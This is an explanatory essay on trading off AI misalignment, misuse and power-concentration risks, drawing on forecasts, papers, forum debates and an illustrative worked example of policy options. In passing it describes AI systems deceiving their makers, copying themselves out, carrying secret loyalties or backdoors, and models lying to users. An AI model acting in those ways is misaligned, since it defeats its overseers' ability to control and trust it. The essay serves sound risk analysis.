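# How to weigh misalignment, misuse and power concentration when protecting against one raises another

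## The three risks and how a measure against one can raise another

A measure that guards against one catastrophic risk from advanced AI sometimes raises another. For example, a rule that keeps the most capable AI models with a few vetted organisations makes it harder for a terrorist to get help from such a model, but it also gives those organisations an advantage that nobody outside can match. Governments, AI companies and the researchers who advise them face many such choices, and much of the argument about them concerns three risks: misalignment, misuse and the concentration of power.

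### The three risks

Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. At worst, such systems take control from humans, an outcome known as AI takeover. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, describes a well-known version in which a company's AI systems help build and align their successors. Each system is more capable than the last and possibly less trustworthy. Eventually one that is already far from what the company wanted deceives its makers, and its successor ends up even further from it. In a July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, finds this story much more realistic than scenarios that rely on a sudden jump in ability, though he expects developers would see warning signs on the way.

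Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. A small group with little laboratory training might ask an AI model how to obtain, grow and spread a dangerous virus, and get competent answers at each step, including advice on why the last attempt failed. In 2025 several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices who want biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an international expert assessment.

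Power-concentration risk is the risk that AI lets a few people gain control that others can no longer check. A power grab, or human takeover, occurs when a person or small group uses AI to seize such control. For example, a head of government might direct thousands of AI agents to audit, investigate and prosecute political opponents. Human officials given that order might leak it, refuse it or resign, but Barak points out that AI systems might do none of these things. Courts and legislatures have also been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not be able to keep up with the executive's actions. Barak also discusses an economic route, in which AI removes the value of most people's labour and a small class of owners gains most of the political power. He thinks that outcome is untenable while democratic government survives.

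These risks overlap. A would-be dictator who takes over a country with AI agents has both misused AI and concentrated power. A government commits misuse when it attacks another country's power grid with AI, but it concentrates power when it uses AI to watch its own voters and stay in office. Published classifications also divide the risks differently. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news item from the sustainable-development institute IISD, describes a scheme that divides them into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and human autonomy). Under that scheme, a power grab could count as malicious use or as a risk to human autonomy.

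One way to separate the three risks is by who ends up in control. If AI systems do, the outcome is an AI takeover, and if a small group of people does, it is a power grab. A misuse catastrophe is a deliberate act of mass harm that leaves nobody in lasting control. This avoids counting a single disaster twice, although one kind can turn into another. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt a coup with AI would have to trust it so much that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself.

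Barak adds two risks that the three categories do not cover. One is a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries. The other is a scenario he calls the "hot mess", in which job losses, smaller attacks, public panic and international tension combine into disaster without any single cause. He guesses that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, it will go badly in this way. Comparing the three risks as separate catastrophes may therefore undervalue measures that mainly keep society stable.

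### Control against distribution

Many proposals for AI policy fall on an axis that Barak calls control versus distribution. Limits on who may use the most capable models, secrecy about AI research and restrictions on open-source models are towards the control end. Wide public access and transparency about how governments and AI companies use their own systems are towards the distribution end. Restricting access lowers misuse risk because fewer people can ask a model for help with an attack. But it raises power-concentration risk because the people who keep access gain an advantage over everyone else, and because journalists, courts and rival firms lose a tool for monitoring those people.

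The conflict is clearest with model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Publishing them lets users train the safeguards away, and IISD notes that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. Keeping them secret leaves control of powerful AI with a few people. The effect on misalignment is less clear. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) argues that open weights make it harder to ensure that everyone deploys a model in an aligned way, but that for now they also help independent researchers with small budgets do safety work.

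Barak leans towards wide access to AI. He worries about measures that reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a few, and he wants safety restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". His employer sells access to such models, though he states that the opinions are his own. This is partly because he expects AI to help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers in the long run, since it makes fixing bugs cheap and gives hospitals and small businesses the round-the-clock security staff they could never afford. He concedes that attackers may adopt the tools sooner. If he is right, wide access eventually lowers misuse risk in that field as well, and the conflict between reducing misuse and avoiding power concentration mostly disappears.

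He is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks refusals by AI models can only delay misuse, because open models keep improving and the information will eventually get out. The delay should be used for early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. How hard it is to choose between control and distribution therefore depends on the weapon, and a single access policy for all of a model's abilities will fit some of them badly.

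Monitoring can partly avoid this conflict by deterring misuse while ordinary users keep their access. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who considers using an American model for an illicit purpose. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but has a reason to stay away if the attempt could expose the whole plan. However, monitoring reduces privacy, which Barak counts among the strongest protections against totalitarian rule. He proposes that only AI monitors read the data, under strict rules about what they may report and how long anyone may store it. Such a system would still depend on whoever writes and enforces the rules.

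Fear of misuse can also push a developer into decisions that raise misalignment risk. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, describes the reasoning ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A laboratory that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse has reason to build a powerful defensive AI before anyone else, which means racing ahead internally while releasing as little as possible. People who think alignment is hard see racing as one of the worst things a laboratory could do. Barak similarly objects to keeping the best systems inside companies and security agencies because failures there can go unnoticed, whereas millions of outside users would notice them.

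### Alignment against misuse

A second conflict arises within alignment research, because an AI system that reliably obeys its user also obeys a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop this point for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity.

Their argument starts with an AGI that has goals its designers did not intend. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system that can plan has a reason to acquire them. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. If the system is also capable of overpowering humanity, AI takeover becomes a serious possibility. The standard remedy is to align the system, so that it tries to do what its designers or users want and has no reason to disempower them.

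An aligned system is just as powerful as a misaligned one, and it serves particular people. If it could dominate humanity, so could whoever directs it, perhaps through a covert takeover or by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. A long plan of that kind needs an AI that sticks to it, and a misaligned AGI would not. Misuse on this scale therefore requires alignment to have worked well enough, so reducing the risk of misalignment can raise the risk of misuse.

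Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "misuse" both for a user persuading an AGI to help with a pathogen and for the designers using it to subjugate everyone else. The definitions above count the first as misuse risk and the second as a power grab. Progress in alignment can therefore raise both risks.

Critics dispute the argument's premises. Some doubt that extreme power would serve most goals better than moderate power, given how hard it is to get. Others expect AGI to act on competing habits learned in training rather than maximise a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that takeover would require little effort from a sufficiently superior system, and that habits which training selects for usefulness could include seeking power. They claim only that the danger is credible. A reader who thinks it unlikely will see less to gain from alignment and more reason to worry about who controls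 the AI.

They also reject the idea that the conflict follows from the meaning of "alignment" alone. The conflict depends largely on whose goals the system follows (call them group A). The danger arises because the system gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside A. If A includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it and the conceptual argument fails. Alignment also comes in degrees. It may be static, so that the system's goals match A's today, or dynamic, so that they keep matching as A's goals change. Dynamic alignment suits a schemer better, because the system follows each revision of the plan. A statically aligned system may become misaligned when A's goals change. So whether the conflict exists in practice is a factual question about the techniques developers use.

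The two philosophers are fairly pessimistic here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well by that prediction. The procedure works for any preferences, so someone with enough access can repeat it with malicious ones. A small amount of further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model a better source of dangerous information once a user gets past the refusals. Developers acknowledged the problem in the 2022 paper that introduced constitutional AI, a variant in which a language model supplies the feedback, warning that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

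This evidence shows plausible routes to misuse, but it does not measure how much any technique changes the chance of a catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative", and they do not recommend giving up on alignment. Even if every technique raised misuse risk somewhat, alignment could be worth it, depending on how that increase compares with the reduction in misalignment risk.

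Companies already try to build AI that refuses bad orders, but safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it. People who can correct a system can also redirect it to bad ends. Barak objects to relying on the AI's own judgment for other reasons. An AI working in a classified setting usually lacks the context to know whether its task is part of a power grab, and he would not want to give it the autonomy to act on its suspicions, for instance by leaking secrets. He would rather give strong AI tools to the people and institutions that oversee those in power.

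Some approaches may escape the conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name three in principle:

- AI that follows learned habits and does not plan;
- AI with closed-ended goals, which a limited amount of power is enough to satisfy;
- alignment to a group so inclusive that nobody is left outside it.

They favour current research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone feeds it inputs designed to subvert it. This helps against manipulation by users without giving anyone finer control over the system's goals. They also see promise in AI control, a set of methods for staying safe even if the AI is working against its developers. But a perfectly robust system that started with bad goals would be hard to redirect, and they expect control methods to be difficult to implement without other downsides.

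The aims grouped under the word "alignment" can also conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish systems that reliably do the task they are given, systems that avoid harmful effects on society, and systems that do not seek to take over. Reducing a language model's tendency to make things up helps with the first two aims, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and so perhaps better at deceiving its overseers. Jha and colleagues leave the size of that effect for experiments to determine.

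### Measures that lower several risks at once

Many measures, such as good security for model weights, protect against one risk without raising another. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note, a thief who steals the weights is effectively in the designers' position and can retrain the model for any purpose, including a power grab. The same security hinders a misaligned system that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers. Independent alignment audits also help reduce more than one risk. Jha and colleagues suggest that outside evaluations may help against both AI systems that work against human interests and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an unscrupulous developer could build into a model.

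Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such measures "uniform improvements". Their candidates include mandatory risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, identity checks on customers and less racing between developers. However, ending a race by merging AI projects may concentrate power. Sources disagree about which measures qualify. Barak considers technical alignment research good in most cases, partly because governments need AI they can trust for oversight. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that much more funding for it would involve the tradeoff with misuse.

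A rough first test is to write down, for each measure, whether it raises or lowers each of the three risks. If it raises none of them, the remaining questions are what it costs and which benefits of AI it gives up. Only when the effects have opposite signs does anyone need to weigh one risk against another. The weighing then goes roughly as follows:

1. Set out the options and their effects on each risk.
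2. Estimate how likely each catastrophe is.
3. Judge how bad each outcome would be, and whether anyone could undo it.
4. Allow for the ways one catastrophe leads to another.
5. Combine the estimates and find where the answer changes, or use a rule that works without agreed probabilities.
6. Decide where further effort does most, and how to divide it among people whose beliefs and values differ.
7. Revise the weights as AI systems become more capable, and keep options open in the meantime.
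8. Check whether the people who did the weighing stood to gain from the result.

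## Setting out the options and their effects on each risk

The first step is to list the options and work out how each would change each of the three risks. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson did this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether the United States should replace its competing AI companies with one AGI project, either by merging them or by shutting down all but the leader. They mostly treat "western" as American because they expect no plausible AGI developers outside the US and China.

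In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress endorsed the idea, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Its opponents include Adam Thierer, who argues against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### How a merger would change each risk

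In Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, a merger affects risk in two stages. It first changes how hard developers race, how well they protect their secrets and how much power each of them has. Those changes then affect the chances of an AI takeover, of dangerous capabilities spreading to attackers ("proliferation") and of a permanent dictatorship.

Racing raises all three risks because a developer in a hurry has less time for safety work and is less able to pause once its systems reach human level, when safety work is particularly valuable. A merger would end competition between American companies and so reduce domestic racing, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation might slow separate companies without a merger. Competition can also favour safety, for instance when companies scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more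 responsible than their rivals.

Merging the American AI companies could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all the companies' computer chips might speed up the US project and lengthen its lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down later without falling behind. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the US back, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government merged the companies in order to beat China, it would find a pause harder to defend politically, however long its lead.

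Hadshar and Davidson also cannot tell whether a merger would improve information security overall, which here mainly means protecting model weights from theft. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready. Better defences would keep out most groups, but China has both the skill and a growing motive to get in. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to reduce proliferation than to stop China from stealing the weights.

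Power concentration almost certainly rises. Without rival projects, fewer outsiders have the expertise and incentive to expose wrongdoing. That makes it easier to hide secret loyalties, meaning undetected biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or a small group. The project also has less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world falls further behind. And it would work more closely with the government, since AI projects have only one president to deal with. Good design could reduce these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But these rules would be a matter of policy, and a government could drop them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

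The paper mentions an exception. If several American companies would otherwise have pulled so far ahead that the US could dominate the world, and a merger slowed them enough for China to keep up, then merging would spread power internationally. The paper gives this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

They find that a merger could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. It would lower proliferation risk and raise power-concentration risk, each by a little or a lot. Their best guess, which they stress is very uncertain, is that a merger is "probably net bad", for three reasons. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a single project from ignoring the checks on it once it was powerful. They expect the race with China to intensify. And they think the US government could regulate and protect several companies well enough to get most of the benefits of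 a merger without the concentration of power.

### Replies to the analysis

*Should there be just one western AGI project* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where it drew a long debate. One commenter rejects its judgment about security, arguing that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another illustrates the point with made-up numbers, in which a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three projects, the thief has to divide the effort and has only a 33% chance with each, but the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if each held the thief to about 21%.

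The calculation assumes that theft attempts succeed or fail independently and that a theft from any one project does as much damage as a theft from the merged project. The authors reply that several projects need not be as secure as one, as long as each is secure enough. They expect that the US government could bring two to five projects up to the top levels of a common scale for protecting model weights. The disagreement is therefore partly about what governments can do, which better evidence could settle.

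A second objection is that building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. If each draw had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, five projects would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. The argument holds even if nobody races, but it assumes that attack is easier than defence, because otherwise the aligned systems could contain the misaligned one.

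One author answers that a single good project might save the others. It could find an alignment method that works for more capable systems, or produce convincing evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. The author would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The objector doubts that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors. The author concedes that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, the author was more worried about racing, because several companies had released models that lied to users and customers had kept using them. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

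Other critics question the relative size of the risks. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people's estimates, and admit they have not modelled how the risks compare. One LessWrong commenter finds it entirely plausible that takeover or proliferation outweighs power concentration. Another points out that a power grab requires humans to stay in control of the AI. If AI takeover is likely, the quality of the first project to reach AGI matters more than the number of projects.

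One response is that a high estimate of takeover risk does not settle the question, because a merger might intensify the race with China and so make takeover more likely. This argument holds only if the added racing with China outweighs the reduced racing at home, and its proponents have said they do not know whether it would.

People also disagree about whether a merger would speed AI up. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note, Xavier O'Rourke argues that a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors, so a merger is more likely to slow AI down. Hadshar tentatively agrees. Someone who worries about misalignment could welcome slower progress because it leaves more time for alignment research. One of the note's authors accepts that this is reasonable but would rather have competent people directing the work than a bureaucracy that slows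 everything indiscriminately.

### The worked example

An invented example shows how to turn such an analysis into something a decision-maker can calculate with. A government has to choose between three arrangements:

- **Single project:** one project under government supervision trains all the most capable models.
- **Open access:** any company may train such models and publish the weights.
- **Licensed projects:** a few companies may train them, but each needs approval before it builds a significantly more capable one, and each sells access under safety rules.

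The following figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real risks.

| Option | AI takeover | Misuse catastrophe | Power grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 8% | 2% | 12% |
| Open access | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Licensed projects | 10% | 3% | 7% |

Each figure is the chance that the outcome happens if the government chooses that option, over the same period for all three. The 12% in the first row is the total chance that a small group uses AI to seize control if the government chooses a single project, not the amount that choice adds to the risk. The effect of switching options is the difference between their rows. Moving from licensed projects to a single project lowers the chance of AI takeover by 2 percentage points and of a misuse catastrophe by 1 point, but raises the chance of a power grab by 5 points.

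Each figure rests on a disputable argument. The example gives open access the highest takeover risk because many developers race and nobody can recall a published model. It also has the highest misuse risk, because users can train the safeguards away, and the lowest chance of a power grab, because many groups hold similar systems. The single project has the lowest takeover risk because the example assumes it races less. Someone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's worry about China might raise that risk from 8% to 11%, which would make it higher than the licensed projects' risk.

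The table alone is not enough to rank the options, because the three outcomes may not be equally bad. Each outcome gets a severity weight on a scale where AI takeover is 1. In this example, a misuse catastrophe has a weight of 0.2, so five count as much as one AI takeover. The weight of a power grab, *s*, is left open for now because it depends on how bad the resulting regime would be and whether anyone could undo it.

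The expected loss of an option is the sum of each probability, in per cent, times its weight:

- Single project: (8 × 1) + (2 × 0.2) + (12 × *s*) = 8.4 + 12*s*
- Open access: (12 × 1) + (6 × 0.2) + (4 × *s*) = 13.2 + 4*s*
- Licensed projects: (10 × 1) + (3 × 0.2) + (7 × *s*) = 10.6 + 7*s*

Loss is measured in points, and one point is as bad as a 1% chance of AI takeover. Which option has the lowest loss depends on *s*. The formulas treat the three catastrophes as separate events, although one can lead to another.

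### Common errors

People often make the mistake of comparing an option with a world that will not happen. For example, they might compare a merger of AI companies with today's separate companies, as if today's arrangement would last. Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, doubt that it would. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to their militaries and economies.

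The comparison can also be too generous to the alternative to a merger. Hadshar and Davidson compare a merger with several well-regulated companies, but they admit that good regulation is hard, especially in such a young field. The LessWrong commenter who made the urn argument adds that rules strict enough to stop racing would amount to centralisation anyway. Hadshar and Davidson disagree, because they count development as centralised only if one project does all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Rules that several companies have to follow still leave several centres of power.

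The result also depends on when the options are compared. Another commenter objects that Hadshar and Davidson seem to compare one project with several at the same date, even though the merged project would have more capable AI by then. Most of the dangers depend on how capable the AI is, so the commenter would compare the options at the same level of capability and count the earlier arrival of that capability as a separate effect. One of the authors replies that even at equal capability, China would try harder to steal from a merged project, because the merger would show how seriously the US government takes AGI.

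Another error is to name only two options. "One project or several?" leaves out the number of projects, who runs them and whether anyone should build AGI soon at all. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and rate each of them on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated international halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
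| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries slow each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They based the ratings on their own judgment, and they favour the halt, which they concede is difficult to implement. Someone who considered only the national project and light regulation would face a hard choice between the risk of misuse and the risks of war and lock-in, and would overlook the halt, which is rated at least as good on every risk. Ratings in words are a good start when nobody has reliable numbers, but they cannot show whether a small rise in one risk is worth a large fall in another.

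Some options combine features of a single project with features of several. In one design that Hadshar and Davidson discuss, a central project does only the pre-training and safety testing, and private companies adapt the models and sell access. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for a project led by a coalition of democratic countries under a temporary arrangement with a fixed end. The degree of government control also varies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of the range.

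Side effects are also easy to leave out. The worked example has no column for war, which a national AGI project could provoke. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions behind the case for racing. These are that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. If so, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Anyone who finds this plausible would need to add a fourth column for war, with its own severity weight, and the single project would probably do badly in it.

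People often judge a policy by its best design when they should consider how it is likely to turn out. A single project could be an accountable institution or a monopoly run by a few people close to the government. Hadshar and Davidson think that the difference between good and bad versions matters much more than the number of projects. One way to allow for this is to average the risk over the versions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the single project is well designed, in which case the chance of a power grab is 6%, and a 60% chance that it is badly designed, in which case it is 16%. The average is (0.4 × 6) + (0.6 × 16) = 12%, the figure in the worked example. A supporter who assumed a good design would enter 6%, half that estimate.

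Hadshar and Davidson point out that if a single AI project would go well, several separate projects probably would too, because both arrangements depend on a competent government, either to manage the one project or to regulate the several. Someone who expects the government to mismanage a single project should therefore not assume that it would regulate several companies well.

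## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

The worked example needs nine probabilities, one for each risk under each option. Nobody can calculate them from past cases, because no AI system has ever taken over and nobody has yet used advanced AI to seize a country. Most published estimates are therefore judgements. Researchers either ask experts and forecasters for numbers, a method known as elicitation, or divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one.

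### The MIT survey of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran one of the broadest expert surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

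For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Participants did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the other scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

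Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralisation and about 17% for misaligned AI. With pragmatic efforts, these estimates fell to 12%, 11% and 9%. Eighteen of the 24 risks had estimates of at least 10% under business as usual, and all 24 stayed at or above 5% with pragmatic efforts.

The order of the three risks is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) mostly overlap. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues also report that people disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level.

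### The Forecasting Research Institute's studies

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, to forecast and debate threats to humanity. Both groups thought biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. They disagreed more about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, and the debate hardly brought the two groups closer.

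The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI advances that happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts were therefore closer on AI progress, but this does not show that they are right about extinction, which no short-term question tests.

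*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views on the danger from AI in 2023 to look for the sources of the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years. In the eighth round, held in April and May 2026, the experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This is a reason to treat older estimates with caution, including those the MIT team collected in late 2025.

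### Estimates for AI-enabled epidemics

Forecasting questions about misuse are the most precise, because a forecaster can picture a specific attack and death toll. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters on the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

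Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, based on tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The 1.5% is therefore the more relevant figure today. However, experts who thought the ability was years away may have imagined a world in which AI had also advanced in many other ways, and they might give a lower number now that it has arrived without those advances.

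*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates an effect of similar size by modelling, using historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts for comparable events. Suppose AI enabled an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a study found that it also helped significantly with the other steps of an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The author stresses that all the forecasts are highly uncertain.

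### Estimates for power grabs

There are fewer estimates of the risk of a power grab than of AI takeover. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the analysis of merging AI projects, gave one in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years is "10% or something". He put the risk of a coup at around 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. He gave no number for the next five years, but said nobody could rule out AI automating AI research within three years and a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later.

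Davidson's reasons are partly political. AI is advancing quickly, the United States hardly regulates the companies that build it, and the president faces weak constraints. Historical frequencies would give a lower figure for a country like the United States. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, nearly all outside mature democracies. He doubts that this record will hold once machines replace soldiers, because plotters would no longer have to persuade soldiers to take part.

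A worldwide figure would have to be higher than one for the United States. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson considers the risk very large in China and Russia because their leaders already control most of what they would need.

He also compares power grabs with AI takeover. He thinks that, technically, an AI could more easily be made secretly loyal to one person than develop hidden goals by accident, because a developer can put great effort into installing the loyalty and hiding it from tests. This is a reason to take power grabs at least as seriously as takeover, but it only addresses feasibility. The likelihood of a secret loyalty also depends on whether someone is willing to install it.

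The gap in estimates for power concentration is narrowing. The MIT survey included power centralisation, and LEAP's ninth round asked about democratic decline in the ten largest economies and about catastrophes caused by AI, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Neither question is specifically about a power grab, since a democracy can decline without AI playing any part.

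### The estimates side by side

| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | 2025–2030 | Business as usual; pragmatic efforts | About 17%; 9% |
| 2022 tournament, from Longterm Wiki | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Experts 3%; superforecasters 0.38% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks | 2025–2030 | Business as usual; pragmatic efforts | 21%; 12% |
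| Williams and colleagues, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | None; AI matches top virologists | 0.3%; 1.5% |
| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone terrorist | One year | Before; after AI helps many more students make a virus | 0.1%; 0.6% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophe from power centralisation | 2025–2030 | Business as usual; pragmatic efforts | 18%; 11% |
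| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 30 years | None; ignoring AI | About 10%; about 2% |

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

The estimates in the table differ in several ways that make it unsafe to conclude that misuse is the most likely catastrophe, with takeover and power grabs close behind.

The categories in the MIT survey overlap, and they are broader than the events in the worked example. The highest figure, 21.5%, is for "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps make a biological weapon fits both this category and the one for weapons, so adding the two would count the same disaster twice. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who expects extreme inequality but no power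 grab could still give it 18%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, defines misalignment as AI acting against ethical standards or human goals, which covers more than takeover.

The threshold for a catastrophe also varies. In the survey, a $100 billion loss and a permanent authoritarian regime could both count as catastrophic, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Earlier forecasting studies by the institute defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, and their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The survey's figures are at least 25 times higher for nearly the same period, probably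 in large part because its threshold is lower.

We can compare estimates for different periods only by assuming how the risk is spread over time. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, its chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 1.5% annual chance of an epidemic then becomes about 7% over five years and 36% over 30. Davidson's 10% over 30 years becomes about 0.35% a year, or 1.7% over five years, about a tenth of the survey's 18% for power centralisation.

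But Davidson expects the risk to arise and be settled within about four years, once AI is powerful enough, rather than stay constant. After that, society might be more resistant to coups than it is now, if the AI systems in government and the army protect the balance of power. So almost none of his 10%, or almost all of it, could fall within a given five-year period, depending on when such AI arrives.

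Some estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. In the survey's first scenario, nobody adds new measures against AI risks, which is unlikely. Davidson set no condition, so his figure presumably allows for some chance that governments respond. Even if two people agree about everything else, the one who allows for a response will give a lower probability than the one who rules it out.

Survey estimates also depend on who answers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through two channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The team acknowledges that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that domain experts tend to give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In the institute's 2023 study, the organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so an average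 of their answers would mostly reflect how many people were invited from each side.

The estimates also depend on how researchers summarise the answers, because a few very worried participants raise a mean much more than a median. If five people give 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10%. The MIT survey reports means, while Williams and colleagues report medians.

The exact wording of a question can also change what an answer means. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on LEAP after a reader found an error in how it had presented one question. The error concerned whether participants had predicted an outcome or how forecasters would judge it.

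### From a headline probability to the effect of an option

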